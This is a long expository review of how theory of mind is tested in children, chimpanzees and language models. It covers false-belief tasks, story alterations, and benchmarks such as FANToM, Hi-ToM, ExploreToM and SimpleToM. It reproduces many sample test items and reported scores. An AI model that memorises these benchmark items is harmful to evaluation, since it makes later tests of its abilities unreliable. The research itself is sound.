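# Theory of mind in language models: how it is measured and whether it can be shaped to match human norms

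## What theory of mind is and what it would mean to match humans

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. People use it constantly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who sees a woman searching her purse concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied the ability in children and apes since the late 1970s, and in recent years researchers have asked the same kinds of question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models now solve the classic tests, but how they do so remains unclear, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. The goal of a model that "matches humans" is also unclear,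 because the phrase can mean at least three things.

### From chimpanzees to Sally and Anne

Premack and Woodruff (1978) brought the term into use when they asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. By their definition, an individual has one if it "imputes mental states" to itself and others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

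Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, froze the last five seconds, and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. She also chose a key for a man trying to get out of a locked cage and a burning wick for a man shivering beside a dead heater. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They conceded that the first experiment could not establish this. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked its next step, or picked what she herself would do in the cage.

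Several commentators at the time raised a further difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) later spelled out in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. An animal can correctly predict what another will do without thinking about the other's mind. For example, if it knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal hunting for food, it can predict from the chocolate's location alone that the other will go to the basket. To get around this, the philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested letting the chimpanzee watch someone change the situation while the man is not looking, then seeing what she expects him to do.

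Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based an experiment for children on this idea in 1983. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it so that children with autism could take it. Their version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard false-belief task. In a false-belief task, a character holds an outdated belief, and the subject must say what the character thinks or will do.

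Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, correctly believing that the marble is still there. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally didn't see this, so she still believes the marble is in the basket, and her belief is now false. When Sally comes back, an experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.

A child who answers from where the marble actually is says "the box", while one who answers from Sally's belief says "the basket". If Anne had not moved the marble, both children would say "the basket", and the experimenter could not tell which of them had considered what Sally believes. The test needs a character with a false belief because the two ways of answering give the same result whenever the character is right about the facts.

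Wimmer and Perner's results show how late children become able to answer from a character's belief. None of their three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Bad memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who erred had forgotten the object's first location only about 20% of the time. A meta-analysis of 178 studies found that children usually begin to pass between the ages of three and five, as Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* reports. Large replications have given little support to claims that infants already pass. Apes understand what others want and whether others know something, but researchers still doubt that apes understand false beliefs.

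Even for children, passing the task takes more than theory of mind, as Bloom and German point out. A child has to follow two characters, remember where the object was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task that involves no false beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes it and asks what the photograph shows. Failing the false-belief task is therefore weak evidence that a child cannot reason about minds, and there is some evidence that even two-year-olds can. When they want help getting a toy down from a high shelf, they name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there.

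Children can also pass a theory of mind test without understanding beliefs. Medical Xpress (2021) described experiments with a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue box to a green one while he is out. Young children may reason that Maxi did not see the move and so will look in the wrong box. With two boxes, the only wrong one is blue, so the children seem to understand his belief. If there is also an empty red box, they guess between blue and red. Researchers call their rule a shortcut, meaning a surface rule that gives the right answers on a test without reasoning about minds. The rule also fails if the mother leaves the chocolate where it was, because Maxi has still seen nothing but is right about where it is.

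### Minds inside minds

Test designers make these stories harder by asking what one character thinks another character thinks. The order of a question is the number of minds nested in it. Suppose Sally looks back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her.

"Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question. The answer is the box, because she saw it go there. "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks it is?" is a second-order question, and the answer is the basket, because Anne doesn't know that Sally was watching. If Ben saw Sally at the window and wrongly assumes that Anne saw her too, he thinks that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the box. Each added person can change the answer, and the reader has to keep track separately of who saw what and who saw whom seeing it.

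Children manage second-order questions at around six or seven, according to Simply Psychology, and *Growing decision-making*, a 2026 paper on school-age children, puts third-order reasoning in late adolescence. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. A model that handles very deep nesting therefore exceeds what most people can do comfortably, which is different from matching them.

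### Beliefs, feelings and who has a mind at all

Mental states include beliefs, such as Sally's about the marble, and emotions, such as her annoyance when she finds the basket empty. Children come to understand them in stages. In North America and Europe, they usually grasp first that people want different things, then that people believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant, then that someone can hold a false belief, and last that a person can feel one emotion and show another. In China, Japan and Singapore, according to the Open Encyclopedia, children grasp ignorance before differences of belief, so the human pattern already varies between places at the age of four.

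Working out that Sally is annoyed also differs from being annoyed along with her. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of specialists to agree on terms. The panel reserved "empathy" for experiencing another person's feelings while still telling them apart from one's own. A con artist may read a victim's feelings very well without sharing them. Similarly, a written test can show whether a model identifies a feeling correctly, but not whether the model feels anything. The panel also preferred "mentalizing" for the general ability and reserved "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, which is applying everyday psychological knowledge. Research on language models has mostly kept the broad use of "theory of mind".

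Both kinds of reasoning assume that there is a mind to reason about. Mind attribution is the degree to which a person or model ascribes a mind to an entity, such as an animal, a machine or itself. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, cite earlier ratings in which American students placed primates, dogs and cats closest to humans in mental ability. Their own experiments included a story about a dog whose owner moves its ball. Asking where the dog expects to find the ball tests reasoning about belief, not how much of a mind people attribute to dogs. Someone could answer correctly while thinking that real dogs don't really have beliefs.

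### How a language model is made

A language model could acquire social ability at more than one of the stages of development that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes. Developers first split a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody sets out to teach the network about minds at this stage, but novels, advice columns and court reports are full of people acting on what they believe. A network that somehow tracks what Sally saw will predict the end of her story better than one that does not. A network that has memorised the story will also predict the ending better, which makes the ability harder to test.

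Everything after this is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples that include the correct answers. Instruction tuning does this with requests and suitable replies, so that the model learns to do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded when a simple rule finds them correct. Safety training discourages harmful replies. Any of these steps could change how a model reasons about people or behaves towards them, whether or not anyone intended it. For instance, a rater who prefers tactful answers is teaching the model something about other people's feelings.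 The wording of a request, or direct intervention in the network's internal activity, can also change the model's reasoning and behaviour later.

### Three ways to match humans

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to an unclear standard. Researchers differ on whether to ask if a model gives the same answers as people or if it computes them the same way. The question about computation needs evidence from inside the model or from cleverly varied tests. This distinction is useful, but the question about behaviour needs to be divided further before anyone tries to shape a model.

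In many papers, matching humans means scoring as well as they do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) calls a model "human-level" if it equals or exceeds people's accuracy, and reserves "human-like" for a system that reproduces people's errors, their uncertainty and the spread of answers across a population. A human-like system may well score lower than a human-level one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores these separately, with one measure for accuracy, another for whether the model repeats typical human errors and a third for response times. Copying human errors is sometimes a strange goal. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recalls a program that used carefully calculated typing errors to fool a judge into taking it for a person, which made it more human but no more intelligent. But a model meant to simulate how real people will respond to something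 has to reproduce their errors too.

Behaving as human norms require is a separate standard. *Normality and the Turing Test* uses Alan Turing's distinction between "laws of behaviour", which describe what people do, and "rules of conduct", which prescribe what they should do, such as stopping at red lights. The paper groups correct and exceptional performance with the rules. That grouping is too broad for social conduct, since a person can be entirely correct about someone's beliefs and use that knowledge to cheat them.

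Premack and Woodruff faced a version of this problem with Sarah. Her choice of photograph might have shown what she thought the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. So they filmed two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and an acquaintance they called Bill, whom she showed no affection for. For most of the problems, she chose between a photograph of the solution and one of a mishap. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith but only twice out of eight for Bill. If she was expressing a wish, scoring her choices as predictions would have made her look poor at theory of mind.

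A story about a violin shows how all three meanings differ. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister Denise moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers, so that the red one now stands where the blue one stood. Vicki has every reason to look in the blue container first, because she left the violin there. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked adults how likely she was to look first in each container. Those who knew where the violin was gave the blue container 59% on average and the red one 34%, while those who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere gave 71% and 23%. Psychologists call this effect of one's own knowledge the curse of knowledge. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5, which put close to 100% on the blue container whatever it was told about the violin. GPT-5 therefore scored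 better than people but did not match how they respond.

The size of the miss depends on which people are used for comparison. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times and found an effect less than half the original size. In their largest run, adults who knew the answer gave the red container 22%, while those who did not gave it 17%. Another run suggests that part of the preference for red is unrelated to knowledge. People gave that container 29% even when the story did not mention the violin being moved, perhaps because the container stood in the old spot. In their first experiment, Farrar and Ostojić used redrawn pictures and a ball in place of the violin, and found an effect as large as the original when the character resembled the participants. Anyone who wants a model to make the same errors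 as people has to decide which of these results it should match.

Suppose Vicki comes back and asks the model where her violin is. Neither the 100% nor the 59% figure determines what the model should tell her. A model that predicts her search perfectly could send her to the green container for no reason without changing its prediction score. Most people would probably say it should tell her the truth, though some would say it should go along with Denise's joke. A developer who wants the model to follow human norms has to choose between these answers.

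## Story tests taken from psychology

The violin story is one of many psychological tests that researchers have given to language models in written form. Most of this work has used false-belief tasks and OpenAI's GPT models, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). After the results of 2023 and 2024, researchers argued over whether the models were following the characters' beliefs or just the familiar pattern of the stories. Those models are now obsolete, but the argument changed how researchers write the tests.

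### Forty new false-belief tasks

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested eleven models, from GPT-1 (2018) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones.

Half of the stories follow the Sally-Anne pattern. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The other half follow the "unexpected contents" pattern. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and does not look inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. A model that tracks both the facts and Sam's belief will write "popcorn" in the first and "chocolate" in the second.

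A model that assumes characters are always wrong would also answer the false-belief stories correctly. To detect this, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each story, each with a small change that makes the character right. Sam looks into the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes him. In the cat story, John watches the move, or Mark phones him about it, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. Each of the four versions also appeared with the two objects or places swapped, which made eight scenarios with two questions each. A model solved the task only if it answered all sixteen questions correctly. Choosing at random between the two words would succeed about once in 65,000 tasks.

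GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of those about contents and 60% of those about moved objects). GPT-3.5-turbo and the older GPT-3-davinci-003 each solved 20%, and the smallest models solved none. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. Once Mark had moved the cat, the model predicted that it would jump out of the box but still predicted that John would look in the basket.

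The controls greatly lowered the score of davinci-003, the older model. It solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study, 60% after the stories were revised at reviewers' request, and 20% once scoring included the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Part of davinci-003's last drop occurred because each task then had sixteen questions instead of four, which gave the model four times as many chances to make a mistake.

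Kosinski used the meta-analysis of 178 studies of children to compare GPT-4 with them, and found that it performed at the level of six-year-olds. Those studies typically used less strict scoring, so the comparison, if anything, underestimates GPT-4. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, wanted researchers to examine simpler explanations, such as associative learning.

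### Small changes to a story

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories from the first version of Kosinski's study and changed each in four ways. After each change, the character should hold a true belief, or at least not the false belief from the original story. The model was davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5. The table shows one pair of stories in paraphrase, with the probability the model gave each word.

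| | Original story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A bag holds popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across it for the first time. She can't see into it. She reads the label. | A bag holds popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic, so its contents are visible. Sam comes across it for the first time and reads the label. |
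| What Sam should believe is in the bag | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| What the model wrote that she believes | Chocolate (99%) | Chocolate (95%) |
| What the model wrote that she loves eating, as she is delighted with her find | Chocolate (82%) | Popcorn (58%) |

The last row shows that the model got at least one question about the clear bag right, but that answer was fragile. In an earlier draft, Ullman had typed an extra space in the middle of the story, and the model had answered "chocolate" to that question too.

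Other changes produced clearer errors. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In separate versions of the cat story, the model still predicted that John would look in the basket when both containers were transparent and when Mark had phoned to say he was going to move the cat. It even gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had put it in the box.

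Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, we should not conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorised the small ones. Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two stories do not show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the clear-bag story because it does not understand transparency, just as a child from a poor family might miss a question on an intelligence test because they do not know what a regatta is.

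Some evidence supports this second reply. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Pi and colleagues in which models avoided some of these errors when the prompt pointed them to the missing step, such as what a clear container lets people see. But transparency has nothing to do with the question about Mark. The two researchers' results for davinci-003 are fairly close, since it failed 80% of the tasks under Kosinski's own controls.

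Ullman did not test people, so it was unclear whether the alterations are trivial for them. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave similar alterations to 757 people as well as to GPT models. The models again did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. A model that gets the clear-container story wrong may therefore still be answering as people do.

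### Irony, hints and faux pas

The main part of the study by Strachan and colleagues tested more than the understanding of false beliefs. They gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, in fifteen separate chats each, and compared the models with 250 people, about fifty per test. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907 people. The team wrote new items for every test that was already public.

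People and all three models scored nearly perfectly on the false-belief test. The other tests were on irony, hints (such as mentioning the heat to get someone to open a window), and faux pas, along with the Strange Stories test, in which the reader has to explain why a character says or does something puzzling. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and Strange Stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and Strange Stories but scored lower on irony, and LLaMA2-70B scored lower than people on all three.

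The order reversed on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt but tended to answer that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. It scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right, but only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. GPT-4's answer was defensible, since the story leaves out what Lisa knew. People infer that she didn't know because they assume a friend would not be so rude on purpose.

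Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers. It might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might have seen several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might have had the right answer but been too cautious to commit to it. They then changed the question to ask whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which fits the third explanation. The researchers suspect that this caution came from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models making unsupported claims.

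A model could still get full marks by always answering "didn't know", because every story in the test contained a faux pas. LLaMA2-70B had scored 100% in all but one run and had beaten people. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker did not know in one version, that the speaker did know in another, and neither in the third. They tested 900 more people on these stories.

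People and GPT-4 changed their answers in both directions, as they should. LLaMA2-70B did not answer differently when the speaker seemed to know than when the story gave no clue. It also claimed in every story that someone had said something they should not have, so its top score on the original test had come from a bias. GPT-4 claimed this in 15% of the neutral stories, close to the 19% for people, which showed that its low score on the original test had hidden a correct inference. GPT-4 still said it was unsure more often than people did, about 42 of 90 neutral stories compared with 28 of 303 responses from people.

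### How many nested minds?

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested deeper nesting of mental states. The paper came out in January 2026, but the models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as marital infidelity and competition at work. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what characters thought or felt and ten about facts. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged one statement.

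Street and colleagues count the reader's own mind as the first order, so their sixth order is fifth order here. The table uses the lower count and shows the share of statements about minds that people and the two best models judged correctly.

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Third | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Fourth | 98% | 82% | 77% |
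| Fifth | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The paper's statistics do not support its best-known claim, that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the deepest level. GPT-4 was right on 52 of 56 statements (93%) and adults on 46 (82%), but Street and colleagues found no significant difference between them. They did find that people were better than GPT-4 one level down. The human scores also conceal how often individuals went wrong, because the researchers marked a statement as right for people if more than half of those who saw it answered correctly.

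The scores do not fall steadily from one order to the next either. Each order had only fourteen statements, so one awkward statement can move a score by seven points. That may be why people did worse at the third order than at the fourth, although the researchers checked the third-order statements for anything odd and found nothing.

The weaker models showed little understanding of the stories. GPT-3.5 got 52% right, about the same as guessing, and Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything. Another Google model, PaLM, scored 59%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, scored 84%. Instruction-tuned models also did better in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared eleven models with children aged seven to ten. According to Babarczy and colleagues, the tuned models matched or beat the children, while the untuned ones did worse than seven- and eight-year-olds.

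### Newer models and altered tests

Babarczy and colleagues ran their own comparison using the Strange Stories. In one, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully tells them that the tanks are in the mountains. Test-takers must explain why he told the truth. They earn two points for saying that the captors will not believe him and will search elsewhere, one for saying only that he wants to save the tanks, and none for saying that he was scared.

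The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3), running each story five times. They also tested thirty Hungarian university students, who read the stories in English. Besides the eight stories about mental states, the set included stories about animals, invented animals and physical events. One altered version removed helpful cues, such as the statement that the captors expect a lie. Another added distractions, such as a concussion the prisoner had suffered.

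GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students'. Both averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 on everything except the invented animals, where the students averaged 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. The other four models scored lower overall. Removing cues lowered the three small models' scores significantly more than the students'. Distractions lowered the scores of the students and of every model but GPT-4o, and no model's scores fell significantly more than the students' did.

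GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still performed well when the stories became less helpful. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the human readers, but there were only thirty of them, all students reading in a foreign language and divided among the three versions. This is modest evidence that GPT-4o matches people in general.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored 1 on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and all but Grok-3-mini (0.67) did so on second-order ones. GPT-5 also got full marks on the Strange Stories. The others lost marks only on sarcasm and double bluffs.

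For the harder part, the researchers rewrote Ullman's alterations in case newer models had seen the originals in training. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and later reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys. With reasoning, Claude answered correctly the first time. Claude scored 1 on each of the ten questions about five of the alterations with reasoning, and averaged 0.7 without it.

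de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at reaching answers they could already find, rather than giving them a new kind of social ability. The Jake story fits this well. Their comparison cannot separate the benefit of writing out the reasoning from that of the reinforcement learning that taught models to do it, because Claude with reasoning switched off has still had that training.

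Two of the alterations were too hard for nearly every model. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower *on* a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both, Adu should see where the flower is when he walks in. GPT-5 earned half marks on the transparent bag, and every other score was zero. De Haan and colleagues think people solve such stories by picturing the room, which is hard for models to do from text.

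The wording may also be to blame. In Ullman's version of the second story, the returning character looks around the room. The rewritten version leaves this out, so a reader could think the question is about where Adu would go before he looks. The study did not test people on its stories, so nobody can tell whether the models' answers are unusual.

### Old tests, new test-takers

Models learn from text that includes these tests and decades of discussion about them, and writing new stories solves only part of this problem. GPT-4 did about as well on new items written by Strachan and colleagues as on the published ones, so it was probably not repeating memorised answers. But the new items kept the logic of the old ones, and a model can learn that pattern too. In its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer,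 which was wrong. Altered stories also become familiar once they are public, as Ullman warned, and other researchers reuse them. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) took its false-belief stories from Kosinski.

The other problem is that psychologists validated these tests on people. Sally's story is hard for a three-year-old partly because the child has to set aside where the marble really is. A model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside, as Strachan and colleagues point out, so the story may not be difficult for it in the same way. So if GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old on one set of tasks, that doesn't imply that it can do the other things that six-year-olds who pass those tasks can do.

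These tests measure what researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to correctly state or predict what someone thinks or does. They are most informative when two stories differ by a single fact that should change the answer. A model that answers both correctly cannot be relying on a rule that ignores that fact. Kosinski's controls excluded the rule that characters are always wrong, and the three-way faux pas stories showed that LLaMA2-70B tended to assume ignorance. Each control works only against a shortcut that someone has thought of, and most of the controls were designed with children in mind. Models may use other shortcuts, which is one reason researchers later generated much larger sets of stories by computer.

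## Purpose-built benchmarks and the shortcuts in them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models. A few dozen handwritten stories are too few to show which kinds of question a model gets wrong, so researchers now produce questions by the thousand. Some write a program that moves characters and objects around and records who saw what, so it can work out the right answers itself. Others have a language model write the stories or conversations and ask people to check them. Either method can leave patterns in the text that reveal the answers.

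### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

Stories often state what their characters know, for example that Carlos did not see the apple move, but people in conversation rarely say such things. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses conversations. It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations written by an OpenAI model, all small talk among people who come and go. In one conversation, Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee, and nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. The model being tested reads the whole conversation, so it has to separate the information in it from what Kailey knows.

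Each piece of missed information comes with six types of question. Two ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, one with a free-text answer and one with two options. Two more ask who could correctly say what breed the dog is, one as a list of names and the other as a yes or no for each person. The last two reveal the breed and ask who knows it, in the same two formats.

All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke. A model that keeps track of this should get all of them right, so Kim and colleagues added a strict score, which gives credit for a set of questions only if every answer is correct. The version of the score they used to compare models with people leaves out the free-text question. When a model gets some variants right and others wrong, they call its success "illusory" theory of mind.

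GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure in 2023, and graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 re-run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Models have clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the re-run used 174 of the 870 sets and replaced the original grading rules with a small language model. GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When told to think step by step, it scored 26.6% in June 2023, though the same version scored 14.8% that October.

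The remaining gap between models and people is harder to judge. Eleven students answered 32 sets of questions, one student per set, and got 28 sets right (87.5%), so one more failed set would have lowered their score by about three points. The students also had to get only three types of question right, while the models had to get five, because Kim and colleagues thought the yes-or-no questions redundant for people and did not ask them.

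Some of the official answers are also questionable. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina later arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The benchmark's answer is that Collin thinks Nina does not know about the tradition, since she wasn't there when he described it. A model in the re-run gave an answer at least as good, that Collin thinks she does know because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

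Other mistakes in the re-run were real. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who joined late knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, leaving people off its lists of who knew something unless they had explicitly shown that they knew it. In 2023, models more often listed people who did not know than left out people who did.

### Stories written by a program

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate longer versions of the Sally-Anne story. Five characters enter a room, and each can move an object before leaving. In half of the stories, characters also make false claims afterwards about where the object is. Every story has five questions, one about where the object really is and four about beliefs, from first to fourth order.

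GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly. He and colleagues also used a strict score that counts an answer only if the model got all the lower-order questions about the same story right too. On this score, GPT-4 fell from nearly perfect on questions about the object's real location to nearly zero on fourth-order questions. It often seemed to answer a simpler question than the one asked. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 60% of the time, although the two correct answers matched only 22% of the time.

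*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong. It has a list of actions, such as entering a room, salting an apple or telling someone something in private. After each action, it updates its record of where everything is, what each character believes, and what each character thinks the others believe. Characters can also watch in secret or miss something because they are distracted. If Diane secretly watches Beth salt the apple, Diane knows about the salt, but Beth does not know that Diane knows.

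ExploreToM extends its stories a few actions at a time. To choose which unfinished story to extend next, it uses a standard search method called A*, which picks the story with the lowest value of

f = g + h

Here g is the share of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly, so the search favours stories on which the model does poorly. The other term, h, steers the search toward the kind of story the researchers want, such as one with a certain number of characters. The program estimates h by trying random continuations of the story, and h is higher when more of them fail to produce that kind of story.

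GPT-4o answered 9% of first-order questions correctly on its hardest type of story, in which objects moved between rooms as well as between containers. It scored 77% on some stories about private chats. Llama-3.1-70B answered no first-order questions correctly on its hardest type of story. The low scores show that the models had serious weaknesses, but not how often they would fail on ordinary stories, because the search looked for failures. The two models also can't be compared on these scores, because each was tested on stories chosen to be hard for it.

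### Knowing what Mary knows, and using it

Hi-ToM and ExploreToM mostly test whether models can tell what characters believe or know. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models use what a character knows to predict and judge what that character does. Language models wrote 3,600 very short stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models must answer whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

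The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

A score of 15% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been repeating the same mistake. It seems to have predicted people's behaviour using facts those people didn't know. In another story, Emily hides a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same wrong answer when told to reason step by step, because its reasoning covered how dangerous the snake was but not whether the neighbour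 knew about it.

Reminding the models of their own answer about what the person knew helped much more than asking them to reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged only 42% of the actions correctly. Some of the errors in judging behaviour may come from the word "reasonable", which is ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is unreasonable given the facts but reasonable given what Mary knows, and the reminder points to the second meaning. This can't explain the errors in predicting behaviour, because those questions don't use the word.

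Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined whether the gap appears elsewhere. On SimpleToM, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on questions about what people know but 28.9% on questions about what they will do. A reminder raised the second score to 63.2%. Because the model's overall score of 51.5% doesn't show this difference, they recommend reporting the two abilities separately. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the questions that required using a belief. The large gap may therefore have more to do with SimpleToM's kind of question than with using beliefs in general.

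The size of the gap also depends on the testing method. Gu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and reported 88.1% on what people know, 38.5% on what they will do and 54.6% on whether it was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues found 26.2% on the last of these. They took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, which may explain some of the difference. Both papers still find a large gap between the model's scores on what people know and on what they will do. Neither tests whether the model can adapt its own actions to another mind, which is called functional theory of mind, because the model only has to predict or judge what someone else does.

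### More kinds of task, and beliefs written out in full

This much variation in results between question types is a reason to test many types at once. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled 46 types of task, with over 8,000 items in Chinese and English that 49 people helped to check. They tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, and found that performance was uneven and some abilities remained weak.

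*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses familiar stories but requires much fuller answers. A model first lists the relevant facts in a story and what each character believes about them, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It then labels each item on a prepared list in seven ways, such as whether it is true, how the character came to believe it and who else has access to the information. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 labelled items.

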